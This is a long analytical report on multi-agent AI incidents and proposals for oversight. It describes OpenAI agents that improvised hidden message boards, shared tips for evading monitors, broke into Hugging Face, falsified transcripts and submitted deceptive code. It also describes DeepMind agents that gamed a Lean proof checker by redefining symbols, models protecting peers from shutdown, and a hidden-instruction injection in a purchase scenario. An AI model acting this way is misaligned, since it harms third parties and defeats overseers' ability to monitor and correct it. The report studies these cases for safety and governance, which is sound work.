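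They closed the routes they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or understand why the communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

Staff had treated the problem as a security flaw in the cache, and the repair removed the messages but not what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while the earlier message board was in use.

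OpenAI already had software that checked models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, but it mainly covered internal coding work rather than research runs like these. Nobody was therefore looking at the agents' reasoning, though it was recorded, often in plain words. The messages were harder to understand because they were strings of abbreviations and agents' names. The agents wrote roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files, most of them in five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person more than four working weeks.

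The attack also slowed because, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR rated as the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why they stopped, but METR suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible.

On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. Some of them ran on a different internal model and were using material that earlier agents had left in the cache. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same attack.

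### Six days and $400,000

The outside investigators visited OpenAI three times, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts (records of what one agent did and wrote), many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, a fast reader would need about 30 years to read them all.

They therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an unreleased research model. METR warns that its analysis agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could have deliberately misled METR, though it found no case of this.

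In one example, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. A person who relied on either summary could easily have missed the deception.

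The data were fairly complete by the end of the investigation. During the second visit, the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and METR rewrote much of its report after OpenAI supplied more. In a final check, investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests, and METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

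The terms of the inquiry also limited it. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased many others. METR says it found the redactions acceptable, but also that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

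### The German wiki

Evidence of a wider pattern emerged within days. In late August, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents found that agents had been using DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. The researchers included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale. Reuters first reported the discovery and put the number of edits at more than 15,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names.

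According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator removed some of them on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. When the agents noticed that pages were disappearing, they warned one another and made backup copies. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down.

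The agents shared test answers and, according to Fortune (2026), tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The moderator had treated the pages as spam. The channel was public and at least partly readable, but outsiders took about three months to work out what it was.

The attribution to OpenAI rests partly on what the agents wrote about themselves. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Many other companies use it too, so this is supporting evidence at best. However, OpenAI's response, as Reuters reports it, was about disclosure. A spokesperson said the activity wasn't related to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in that incident report, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents.

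Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether the case showed that disclosure rules should be mandatory, a question discussed in the later section on law.

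The wiki activity may well have had no direct link to the attack, but it helps explain the attack because it overlapped with the first message board in the cache and involved the same behaviour.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the impossible tasks drove the agents to it. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

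(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. (The unsolved share, 22%, is lower than the developers' estimate of impossible tasks, perhaps because the scorer accepted flags that models had obtained by other routes.) Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. This is strong evidence about which agents went looking for help. It doesn't explain why they helped others with different tasks.

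Training is a better explanation for that. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it had trained the research model specifically for persistence and teamwork. In its later review, it found rare cases where models had used improvised channels during training and the training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI considers training a likely cause, but METR didn't investigate it.

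The third possibility is a general disposition to help other agents, which might appear without impossible tasks or this particular training. METR found that agents usually shared discoveries freely and saw none try to benefit from the group without contributing. It also mentions improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents. But Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another when they had contradictory orders, so any such disposition probably depends on whether the agents' goals are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% share doesn't settle the question either, because the reports don't give the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model.

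These explanations can all be partly right. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to search, training made a message board an obvious idea, and the mistaken belief about the scorer gave them a common goal. OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack may have needed such a combination, but the message boards evidently didn't, since agents had already built one in May over a missing file and others had used the wiki.

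Running the same test with only solvable tasks, or with a model that had no training in teamwork, would help distinguish between the explanations. Outsiders can't do this with the original research model. METR never had access to it, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family. It removed the shared cache from its research environment and began restricting network access through several independent layers, so that a single flaw would no longer be enough for a model to reach the internet.

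It is also extending its monitoring of chains of thought and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. In June, by contrast, staff correctly identified a message board but let the agents continue.

OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on a case it already knew about, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises. An hour is also a long time on such a board, because at the rate of the first three hours, the agents would have sent about 400 messages before anyone had to decide.

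OpenAI also reports that the safeguards in its public products can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though it calls these experiments preliminary. Such a reduction may not be enough for a group this large. If the number of attackers also fell a hundredfold, 700 would become 7, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for everyone else.

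The monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend, as they did in July. Many tried to alter the records of their actions, but METR found no evidence that any tried to disguise its reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the models may have had little reason to disguise it because OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought.

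## Google DeepMind's 100 agents: cheating and whistleblowing

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents official communication channels, whereas OpenAI's agents had had to improvise their own. It told the agents not to cheat, but 14 did, and 24 objected to the cheating. Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026. They argue that operators should provide communication channels and monitor them, because agents without a legitimate channel will make one that nobody monitors.

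### Seventy-one problems and a shared library

All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own isolated environment. They had the same core instructions but different mathematical personas, according to the technology site tbreak. The researchers told them to collaborate like participants at a scientific conference on 71 problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some problems were easy exercises, and others were unproved conjectures, such as the claim that no Fermat number (3, 5, 17, 257 and so on) is divisible by a square larger than 1.

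The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs. They could also report bugs and grievances privately to the organisers. Their instructions required genuine proofs and said that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. The first accepted proof of a problem closed it to the other agents, so they competed as well as collaborated.

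### Proving a different theorem

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions in the file, but it can't check whether those definitions are the ones the researchers intended. The experiment's checker searched each submission for four banned commands, confirmed that the fixed parts of the file were unchanged, and ran Lean. It didn't check that the theorem still had its original meaning.

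Agents could use the editable part of the file to redefine symbols that appeared in the theorem. For example, if an agent redefines "square-free" to mean "equal to itself", the conjecture that every Fermat number is square-free has a one-line proof. The text of the theorem is unchanged, but it now expresses a different, trivial statement, and Lean correctly confirms the proof of that statement.

An agent called prover-theta discovered this after running into a bug, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The checker had cut off one of the agent's answers because of its brackets, and the agent worked around the problem. It then noticed the larger flaw and saved it in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs.

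By that time, 57 minutes into the run, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. The other 34 were marked as solved within the next 27 minutes, so on a chart of solved problems the cheating would have looked like a sudden doubling of the agents' productivity. The method spread through the library because the system automatically added every accepted proof to it. Agents that went there to study good technique found the false proofs, worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. Some also passed it on in direct messages.

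### Cheats, converts and objectors

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 (37%) used it. The headline figure of 14% is much lower because it includes the unaware agents, whose honesty was never tested. Those agents might have behaved differently from the 38 if they had known, since the 38 included the agents that had looked most closely at other agents' work.

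Anthropic's experiments showed that copies of one model often make the same mistake, but in Google DeepMind's study such copies took opposite sides. Because the underlying model was the same, the split must have come from the agents' different personas, random variation and what each agent happened to see.

The agents that switched to cheating were mostly responding to what happened to other agents. The threat of losing credit initially deterred prover-mu, but after it saw false proofs enter the library without penalty, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats with genuine mathematics, but switched after losing problems to them.

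The rule that closed solved problems put honest agents at a disadvantage. If the last 34 problems closed at an even rate over 27 minutes, an agent that picked one at random and needed 20 minutes for a genuine proof had only a 7 in 27 chance, about 26%, of finishing before another agent claimed it.

### Complaints that nobody read

The objectors refused to cheat and also reported the cheating. After losing a difficult problem, prover-beta examined the library, found the redefinitions and told three other agents that they had "been swindled". It filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the system's integrity. Another agent, prover-rho, reproduced the flaw in a test file but didn't submit the file. It posted a warning on the public board, reported the method to the organisers and quit.

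A third agent, prover-phi, demanded that the organisers take credit away from the agents that cheated and reopen the problems. It had guessed that the organisers planted the unsolved problems to test the agents' alignment. The guess was probably wrong, since The Next Web reports that the organisers set out to study collaboration. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because an agent that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

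Several objectors, and even some converts, proposed technical repairs. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that they wanted the checker to look for redefined symbols and to compare the finished theorem with the intended one in an isolated environment. This would have fixed the cause of the problem, whereas banning more commands would have left other ways to cheat.

None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards. The agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise another agent. The boycotts may have helped the cheating agents by reducing competition. Most agents remained unaware of the exploit despite the warnings on the public board.

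OpenAI's new target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern would have been too slow to save the remaining problems. The damage was reversible because the organisers could recheck the proofs later, but a payment or a break-in is harder to undo.

### The argument for official channels

One response to the cheating is to fix the checker, as EinsteinArena's organisers did when agents reached the limits of its verifier. Paglieri and colleagues consider this inadequate because it leads to a contest in which the agents looking for flaws have the advantage of speed and persistence. Their argument is less convincing for Lean than for most other work, because a checker that tested whether the theorem still meant the same as the original would have blocked all cheating of this kind. Tasks such as writing a report or negotiating a price have no equivalent check.

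They therefore draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. They treat the library as a shared resource that false proofs can pollute. They recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences, procedures for settling disputes, and rules that the agents help to make. In this experiment, for example, a challenge could have suspended a suspicious proof and reopened the problem, and an agent could have lost its right to submit after a second offence.

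Communication is central to the proposal. In passages quoted by The Indian Express, Paglieri and colleagues write that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. They recommend that operators instead offer channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored". Agents have less reason to build a hidden board if the official one is more useful, and people and other agents can inspect what they write on the official board.

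### How well the experiment supports it

The experiment doesn't directly test whether agents without an official channel improvise one, because all 100 agents had several. The evidence for that comes from the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised, but those cases don't show whether an official board would have prevented the hidden ones. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same tasks, provide an official board to only one group, and count the unsanctioned messages in each.

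The researchers also did not test the arrangement they recommend. Their channels kept records, but nobody was monitoring them and there were no sanctions. The experiment is good evidence that recording alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that monitoring and sanctions would have worked.

The detailed figures also come from a single run. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same split appeared in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely, but neither gives the number of runs. All the runs used one model, and the contest gave agents an unusually strong reason to hurry.

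The cheating also spread through the official library. Agents that couldn't read it would probably have cheated less, although Prover-theta found the flaw alone and other copies of the model might have too. The argument reported by The Next Web, that cutting off communication would have removed the agents' ability to audit one another without preventing the cheating, is only partly right. The objectors used the library for evidence and sent their warnings through the board and direct messages. An operator could therefore leave the board and direct messages open and delay adding proofs to the library until they had passed a stricter check.

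Comparing this case with the Hugging Face attack seems to favour official channels. DeepMind's agents had somewhere to complain and used it, whereas Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents had tried to report or stop the others. However, the two groups may have differed from the start. Anderson argues that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the hidden board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which could explain why none objected. He wrote while outside investigations were still under way and called his reading of the incident somewhat speculative. If he is right, an official channel also has the advantage of including agents that are likely to object.

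### Would sanctions work?

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment relevant to whether agents respond to the punishment of others. Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repair tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by editing the test, which the rules prohibited. Some agents read that another agent had edited the test without penalty, while others read that the edit had been blocked or reversed as a violation.

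No agent edited the test in the two groups' 104 runs. None did in the 46 runs without news of another agent either, so there was no cheating for the punishment to deter. The result suggests that hearing about one unpunished cheat isn't enough to make these models cheat. The DeepMind agents that started cheating had seen many false proofs succeed and were losing problems to them, so competition may have mattered more than example. Each combination of model and conditions had only two to seven runs, too few to rule out occasional cheating.

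Agents edited the test in only three runs, all after a forged message that someone in authority had allowed it. In any system where agents can change rules or impose penalties, a cheat could pretend to speak for the organisers, so the system would need a reliable way to prove who had sent an instruction.

Collective rules also depend on who is in the majority. If the 38 agents that knew about the flaw had voted on whether to punish its use, the objectors would have won 24 to 14. If six objectors had changed sides, the cheats would have won 20 to 18 and could have used the same power to punish the remaining objectors.

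### Agents as overseers of other agents

DeepMind's objectors were good at detecting and explaining a problem, but they also had a reason to look for it. When agents compete for credit, each benefits if a rival's false proof is exposed. An agent that a company appoints to assess another agent has no such incentive. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, 2026) also reports that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown.

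Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics suspect the models recognised the scenarios as simulations, and others object to describing the behaviour in human terms. Yujin Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. Whatever the motive, a false assessment is a problem for a company that relies on one agent to assess another.

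*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a small replication, found the same tendency in five models. In the four models used for a further comparison, the tendency was about as strong when the subject was a human employee facing dismissal. This suggests that the models are generally reluctant to cause serious harm to whoever they are assessing, rather than loyal to other AI models. This reading also makes the result easier to reconcile with DeepMind's, because the objectors there demanded the loss of credit, a much milder penalty than shutdown.

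Anderson also recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they oversee, preferably one from another family, since copies tend to share mistakes. If DeepMind had picked an auditor at random from the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, it would have had a 37% chance of picking one that cheated. A random panel of three would still have had a cheating majority about 30% of the time. An auditor that wasn't trying to win problems itself might behave better, but the experiment didn't test that.

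People who can check an overseer's reports depend less on its honesty. Checking was difficult for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had to delegate most of their reading to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, saw no strong reason to expect those agents to sabotage the work but doubts that this will remain true, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Checking was easier for DeepMind's organisers because Prover-rho's bug report named the method. A person who read it in time could have reproduced the flaw and closed the library before more agents copied the method.

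## Proposals for keeping agent interaction open to oversight

Google DeepMind's researchers want official, monitored message channels because the company's agents filed accurate complaints that nobody read in time. Other proposals go further. K. Eric Drexler suggested building capable systems out of limited services, so that no component needs goals of its own. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his colleagues leave the agents as they are and focus on how agents interact, proposing identifiers, records and ways to undo what an agent has done.

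### A bridge designed by services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against picturing very capable AI as a single mind with long-term goals. People use AI for tasks such as translation, and AI can also help develop new AI services. A system that could provide any service people asked for, including new ones, would be generally intelligent for practical purposes. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Its products can include agents, but progress doesn't depend on them.

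Suppose a town has 4 million euros for a footbridge. A workflow of the kind Drexler describes might run like this:

1. The council sets the requirements, such as the budget and the height of flood the bridge must survive.
2. Five design services, built on different models, each produce a plan. They can't see one another's plans, and each stops when it has delivered its own.
3. Critics check the plans for weak structure, wrong costs and flood damage. They don't know which service wrote a plan, and they keep no memory of earlier ones.
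4. Another service predicts which plans residents would object to, and why.
5. The council receives three plans with their costs, benefits and risks. It picks one or rejects them all.
6. Further services order the steel and schedule the work within the plan's budget. A monitoring service reports any departure from the plan to the town's engineer.

Only the council wants to get a bridge built. A design service's job ends with a plan, so acquiring extra money or computers would only add to its costs. Drexler argues that when a task has limited time, scope and resources, stronger optimisation tends to reduce side effects, because side effects are waste.

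A design service and a critic could still cooperate to get a bad plan approved. The critic would have to recognise its partner and have something to gain later, which is difficult without memory and with rival critics checking the same plan. Drexler concludes that such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments support his point about memory, since their programs priced almost competitively when they couldn't remember past prices. But OpenAI's agents stored their notes in a software cache, so the builder of a workflow also has to make sure that the services can't store memories elsewhere in the system.

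### Objections to the services model

One objection is that dividing the work may lose the capability. A change to the bridge's foundations can alter the deck, and five narrow services might miss a connection that one designer would see. Drexler replies that high-level design already consists of distinct subtasks, and that people also carry out their largest projects through organisations with specialised roles. Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that the effect of dividing work depends on the task, since teams helped with financial analysis but did badly at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Bridge design probably includes both kinds of task.

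Language models have also changed the components. Drexler expected many specialised systems, but a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He has since accepted that this considerably weakens, but does not refute, his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complex. He still thinks that general models work better and more reliably when people adapt them to a defined role. The bridge workflow is still possible, since one general model could fill every role under different instructions. However, only its training, instructions and access would keep a general model to the role of critic, whereas a program that could only calculate loads would need no such restraint.

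Competition also makes human oversight harder to maintain. A town that lets its system choose the plan and order the steel immediately will finish sooner than one whose council has to meet. Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight adds value to a design. He is surely right about the bridge. If construction takes ten months and the council takes a week to choose, the schedule grows by about 2%. But many of the jobs people now give to agents are small and fast. A petrol station that took a week to respond to a rival's price cut, for example, would lose its customers. Drexler later wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he sees little value in doing so.

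The hardest objection to answer is that a group can behave like an agent even if none of its parts does. The philosopher Christian List, interviewed in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (2026), is known for the idea that companies and states are best understood as goal-directed agents. A company can pursue profit for decades even if each employee is only doing a job. Drexler argues that a system of competing services needn't act as one agent with one goal. But he expects selection to produce some drives in the system as a whole, such as a tendency to acquire resources, because successful services spread. In the 2019 report, he left the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour to further study.

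The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of those conditions. Baronchelli, in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), points out that the agents needed an objective, useful abilities, openings they could exploit and a way to share information, but no commander with a view of the whole operation. The bridge workflow removes most of the means of sharing information, because its services communicate only along routes the builder has chosen. That requires one builder who controls the whole workflow, and agents belonging to different owners have no such builder.

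### One purchase between two agents

In the Noema essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with full holds, so fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. In the same way, well-behaved agents can lose out to badly behaved ones. Bariach and Law conclude that people should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning individual models. Something close to what they describe happened with Google DeepMind's prover-nu, which started cheating after losing problems to cheats.

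Fining boats that ignore the warning is the obvious remedy, but it depends on being able to identify them. If ignoring the warning earns a boat 2,000 euros and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 10,000 euros to make the trip unprofitable on average. If the boats carry no identifying numbers, the chance of identifying an offender is close to zero, and almost no fine is large enough.

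*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for agents, along with other infrastructure for their interactions. It draws a comparison with road safety, which depends on traffic lights and roundabouts as well as on driver training. An invented purchase shows how the parts fit together. Lena, a café owner, tells her agent to buy a used espresso machine for at most 3,000 euros. A dealer's agent offers one for 2,400.

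The two agents first exchange agent IDs. An ID belongs to an instance, which is a model with its tools, memory and history for one user, so two cafés' agents have different IDs even if they use the same model. A cryptographic scheme prevents other agents from faking these IDs. An ID can also carry certificates, for example that Lena's agent is allowed to spend up to 3,000 euros, or that the dealer's agent deletes customers' data after a sale.

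The dealer can't sue an agent, so identity binding verifies who Lena is and links her to her agent. A trusted intermediary can hold her name without telling the dealer and release it if there is a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation.

Lena's agent enters the dealer's shop through an agent channel, which keeps agents' traffic separate from other traffic. If a harmful message starts spreading between agents, the dealer can close this channel and continue serving people. The agents agree on a price, and Lena's payment goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the coffee machine arrives. Software can enforce such an agreement if it can check the condition. For example, it can check a courier's delivery scan, but not whether the machine works.

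Finally, Lena has an oversight layer, which detects actions that need a person and lets her intervene. She has set it to refer anything above 3,000 euros to her, so this purchase goes through without her.

The next morning she finds a bill for 2,900 euros. The dealer's product page contained a hidden sentence instructing visiting agents to add a 500-euro service plan, and her agent added it. The total stayed within every limit she had set. But both agents had accepted a condition, which Chan and colleagues suggest, that voids the sale if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. The monitor asks each side for its log, matches the logs using the IDs, and finds the hidden sentence. The escrow service then returns the money.

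Lena's agent also files an incident report with the ID of the dealer's agent. If thirty other buyers have reported the same ID, investigators can recognise a pattern that no single buyer could see. An ID can also connect an agent to any sub-agents it created to split up a harmful job.

The reversal was easy here because the money was still in escrow. If the dealer's agent had extracted Lena's customer list instead, nobody could have reversed the disclosure. Reversals also cost honest dealers money. If each one costs the dealer 200 euros in transport and lost time, and one sale in a hundred ends that way, the dealer has to add 2 euros to every price. If hijacking becomes common and the rate rises to one in ten, the dealer has to add 20 euros. A buyer who can always get her money back also has less reason to supervise her agent. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal as insurance, with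 the user paying a premium or a share of the loss.

The certificates are reliable only if their issuer is. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did none of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because lax certification attracts the sites that most need a certificate. A certificate can also go out of date, because an agent can change while keeping the same ID, as many servers in the public MCP registry have.

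### Markets with walls and brakes

Identifying Lena and the dealer doesn't help when each sale is proper but the overall result is harmful. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that although an owner authorises each bargain her agent makes, nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains. IDs trace a sale to Lena and the dealer, who didn't set those terms and can't change them.

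Google DeepMind researchers address the oversight of agent interaction in two 2025 papers. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls markets where agents trade with one another a sandbox economy and considers how separate it should be from the human economy. It warns that, on the present course, such an economy will emerge by accident and spill over into the human one. *Distributional AGI Safety* addresses a concern about group agency, that general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents. It proposes deliberately designed markets, fully or partly closed off, with speed limits and circuit breakers.

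A closed market might let agents trade computing time for credits that nobody can exchange for money. If the market collapsed, the losses would be in credits. But the agents couldn't buy anything outside it, such as an espresso machine for Lena. A more useful market needs connections to the real economy, and its designers can put their checks at those connections.

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when some measure passes a limit. Baronchelli recalls two booksellers on Amazon whose programs set prices by tracking each other, until a textbook about flies cost $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. Suppose the book starts at $50, one program always charges 1% less than the other, and the other charges 25% more than the first. Each round then multiplies the price by

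0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375,

and after 61 rounds it is about $22 million. A breaker that trips when a price has doubled would stop this after four rounds, at $117. A speed limit works differently. At one round a day, the 61 rounds take two months, and somebody will probably notice. At one round a second, they take a minute.

Circuit breakers are good at catching sudden movements, such as the US stock market's Flash Crash of May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening. But a breaker set to trip when prices double would have missed the collusive prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, which settled at most 31% above the competitive level. Somebody also has to choose the right measure in advance. A limit on messages between OpenAI's agents would have tripped within minutes, but OpenAI had meant the agents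 to work alone, and it would have had to think of counting messages in a software cache.

### What companies had built by the end of 2026

Chan and colleagues expected oversight layers and reversals to be useful sooner than IDs, because they help an owner even if nobody else adopts them, while an ID is of no use until other people's systems recognise it. Most of the products that companies described in 2026 also help an owner without wider adoption.

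Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* reports that, at a finance and AI event in September, a representative of the payment company OnePay said it has "spend pockets" that cap what an agent can do. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, said it was building a policy engine that lets an agent log in to a site and look around but not buy anything. These are the companies' own statements, without test results. Another speaker, the founder Ilan Zerbib, gave an example of why such controls are necessary. He had asked his agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury one without asking him. Browserbase's rule would have blocked the booking, but a spending cap would have done so only if the hotel cost more than the cap.

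El Financiero's *Los agentes inteligentes que pueden ayudarnos a ponernos de acuerdo* (2026), an opinion column, lists some of the larger companies' products. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in an isolated environment and holds the agent's credentials, and the related NemoClaw manages the rules for the agent's network access. The big cloud platforms offer tools for observing what agents do and ways for agents to pay each other.

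These are mainly controls that an owner applies to its own agents, so the dealer's agent can learn little from them about who is responsible for Lena's agent. The A2A agent card is probably the closest thing to a shared identifier in wide use, but it identifies a service at a web address, not the particular instance that made a deal.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a small test of an agent market, which Baronchelli describes. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees, negotiating in Slack without human intervention. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger model (Opus 4.5) or a weaker one (Haiku 4.5). People with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model didn't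 notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as almost equally fair.

Attribution wouldn't have helped the sellers, because they already knew who had bought the bike. A record of their own sale wouldn't have helped either, since it doesn't show what a better agent would have got. Chan and colleagues' certificates could help somewhat, because they can state an agent's capabilities. A seller could then tell her agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself, though in a market full of strong agents she might have few buyers left.

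### Privacy, delay and power

Tracing an agent to its owner requires collecting information about owners. If records of an ID's activity leak, attackers could learn which owners are worth robbing and which websites their agents visit, and then plant hidden instructions on those sites. Less anonymity also makes life harder for whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't be appropriate for every use of agents. It isn't justified for a question about the weather, though it probably is for a purchase of 2,900 euros.

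Oversight also takes time, and people who receive too many warnings ignore them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure. An automated overseer would be faster than a person, but a capable one costs money for every action it checks, and a cheaper one misses more problems.

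A registry that issues IDs can also refuse them, which gives it power over everybody who needs one. Software suppliers already have similar power over access to their products. According to El Financiero, some admit only their own agents, and others admit outside agents but charge for each operation. If Lena's bookkeeping supplier admitted only its own agent, she would have to use it even if it was bad. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers the arrangement in markets, where different institutions hold different powers. In the espresso sale, one organisation could issue the IDs, another could hold Lena's name and a third could rule on reversals. No single organisation could then both shut her out and judge her complaint. This would take more coordination and create more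 places from which her name could leak.

Some agents will stay outside any scheme. Only the owner can monitor an agent that runs on the owner's computer, and nothing forces the owner to register it. Chan and colleagues rely largely on agents and websites refusing to deal with unidentified agents, much as browsers warn people about unencrypted sites. Websites would find this hard to enforce, because ordinary programs without IDs also visit them and the usual tests for telling people from machines are unreliable.

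Refusing to deal with unidentified agents works only on agents that want to do business. A dishonest dealer's agent has to identify itself if it wants Lena's money, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and didn't need anyone's consent. An ID on their traffic could have led investigators to OpenAI much sooner than the week it took. OpenAI could attach such IDs at the edge of its network so agents couldn't leave them off, but these agents had found ways out that OpenAI didn't know about.

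## Laws and official standards for interacting agents

At the end of 2026, no general law in the EU or the United States requires the identifiers, escrow and reversals that protected Lena's café. The EU's AI Act covers agents through rules for AI models and for the products built on them. US states regulate the developers of the largest models, while the federal government relies on technical standards and voluntary commitments. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents.

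### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a typical agent contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, with tools, an interface and a purpose. The company that develops a system is its provider, and a company that uses it is a deployer. The Commission calls its view of agents preliminary.

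| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model | Model provider | August 2025 |
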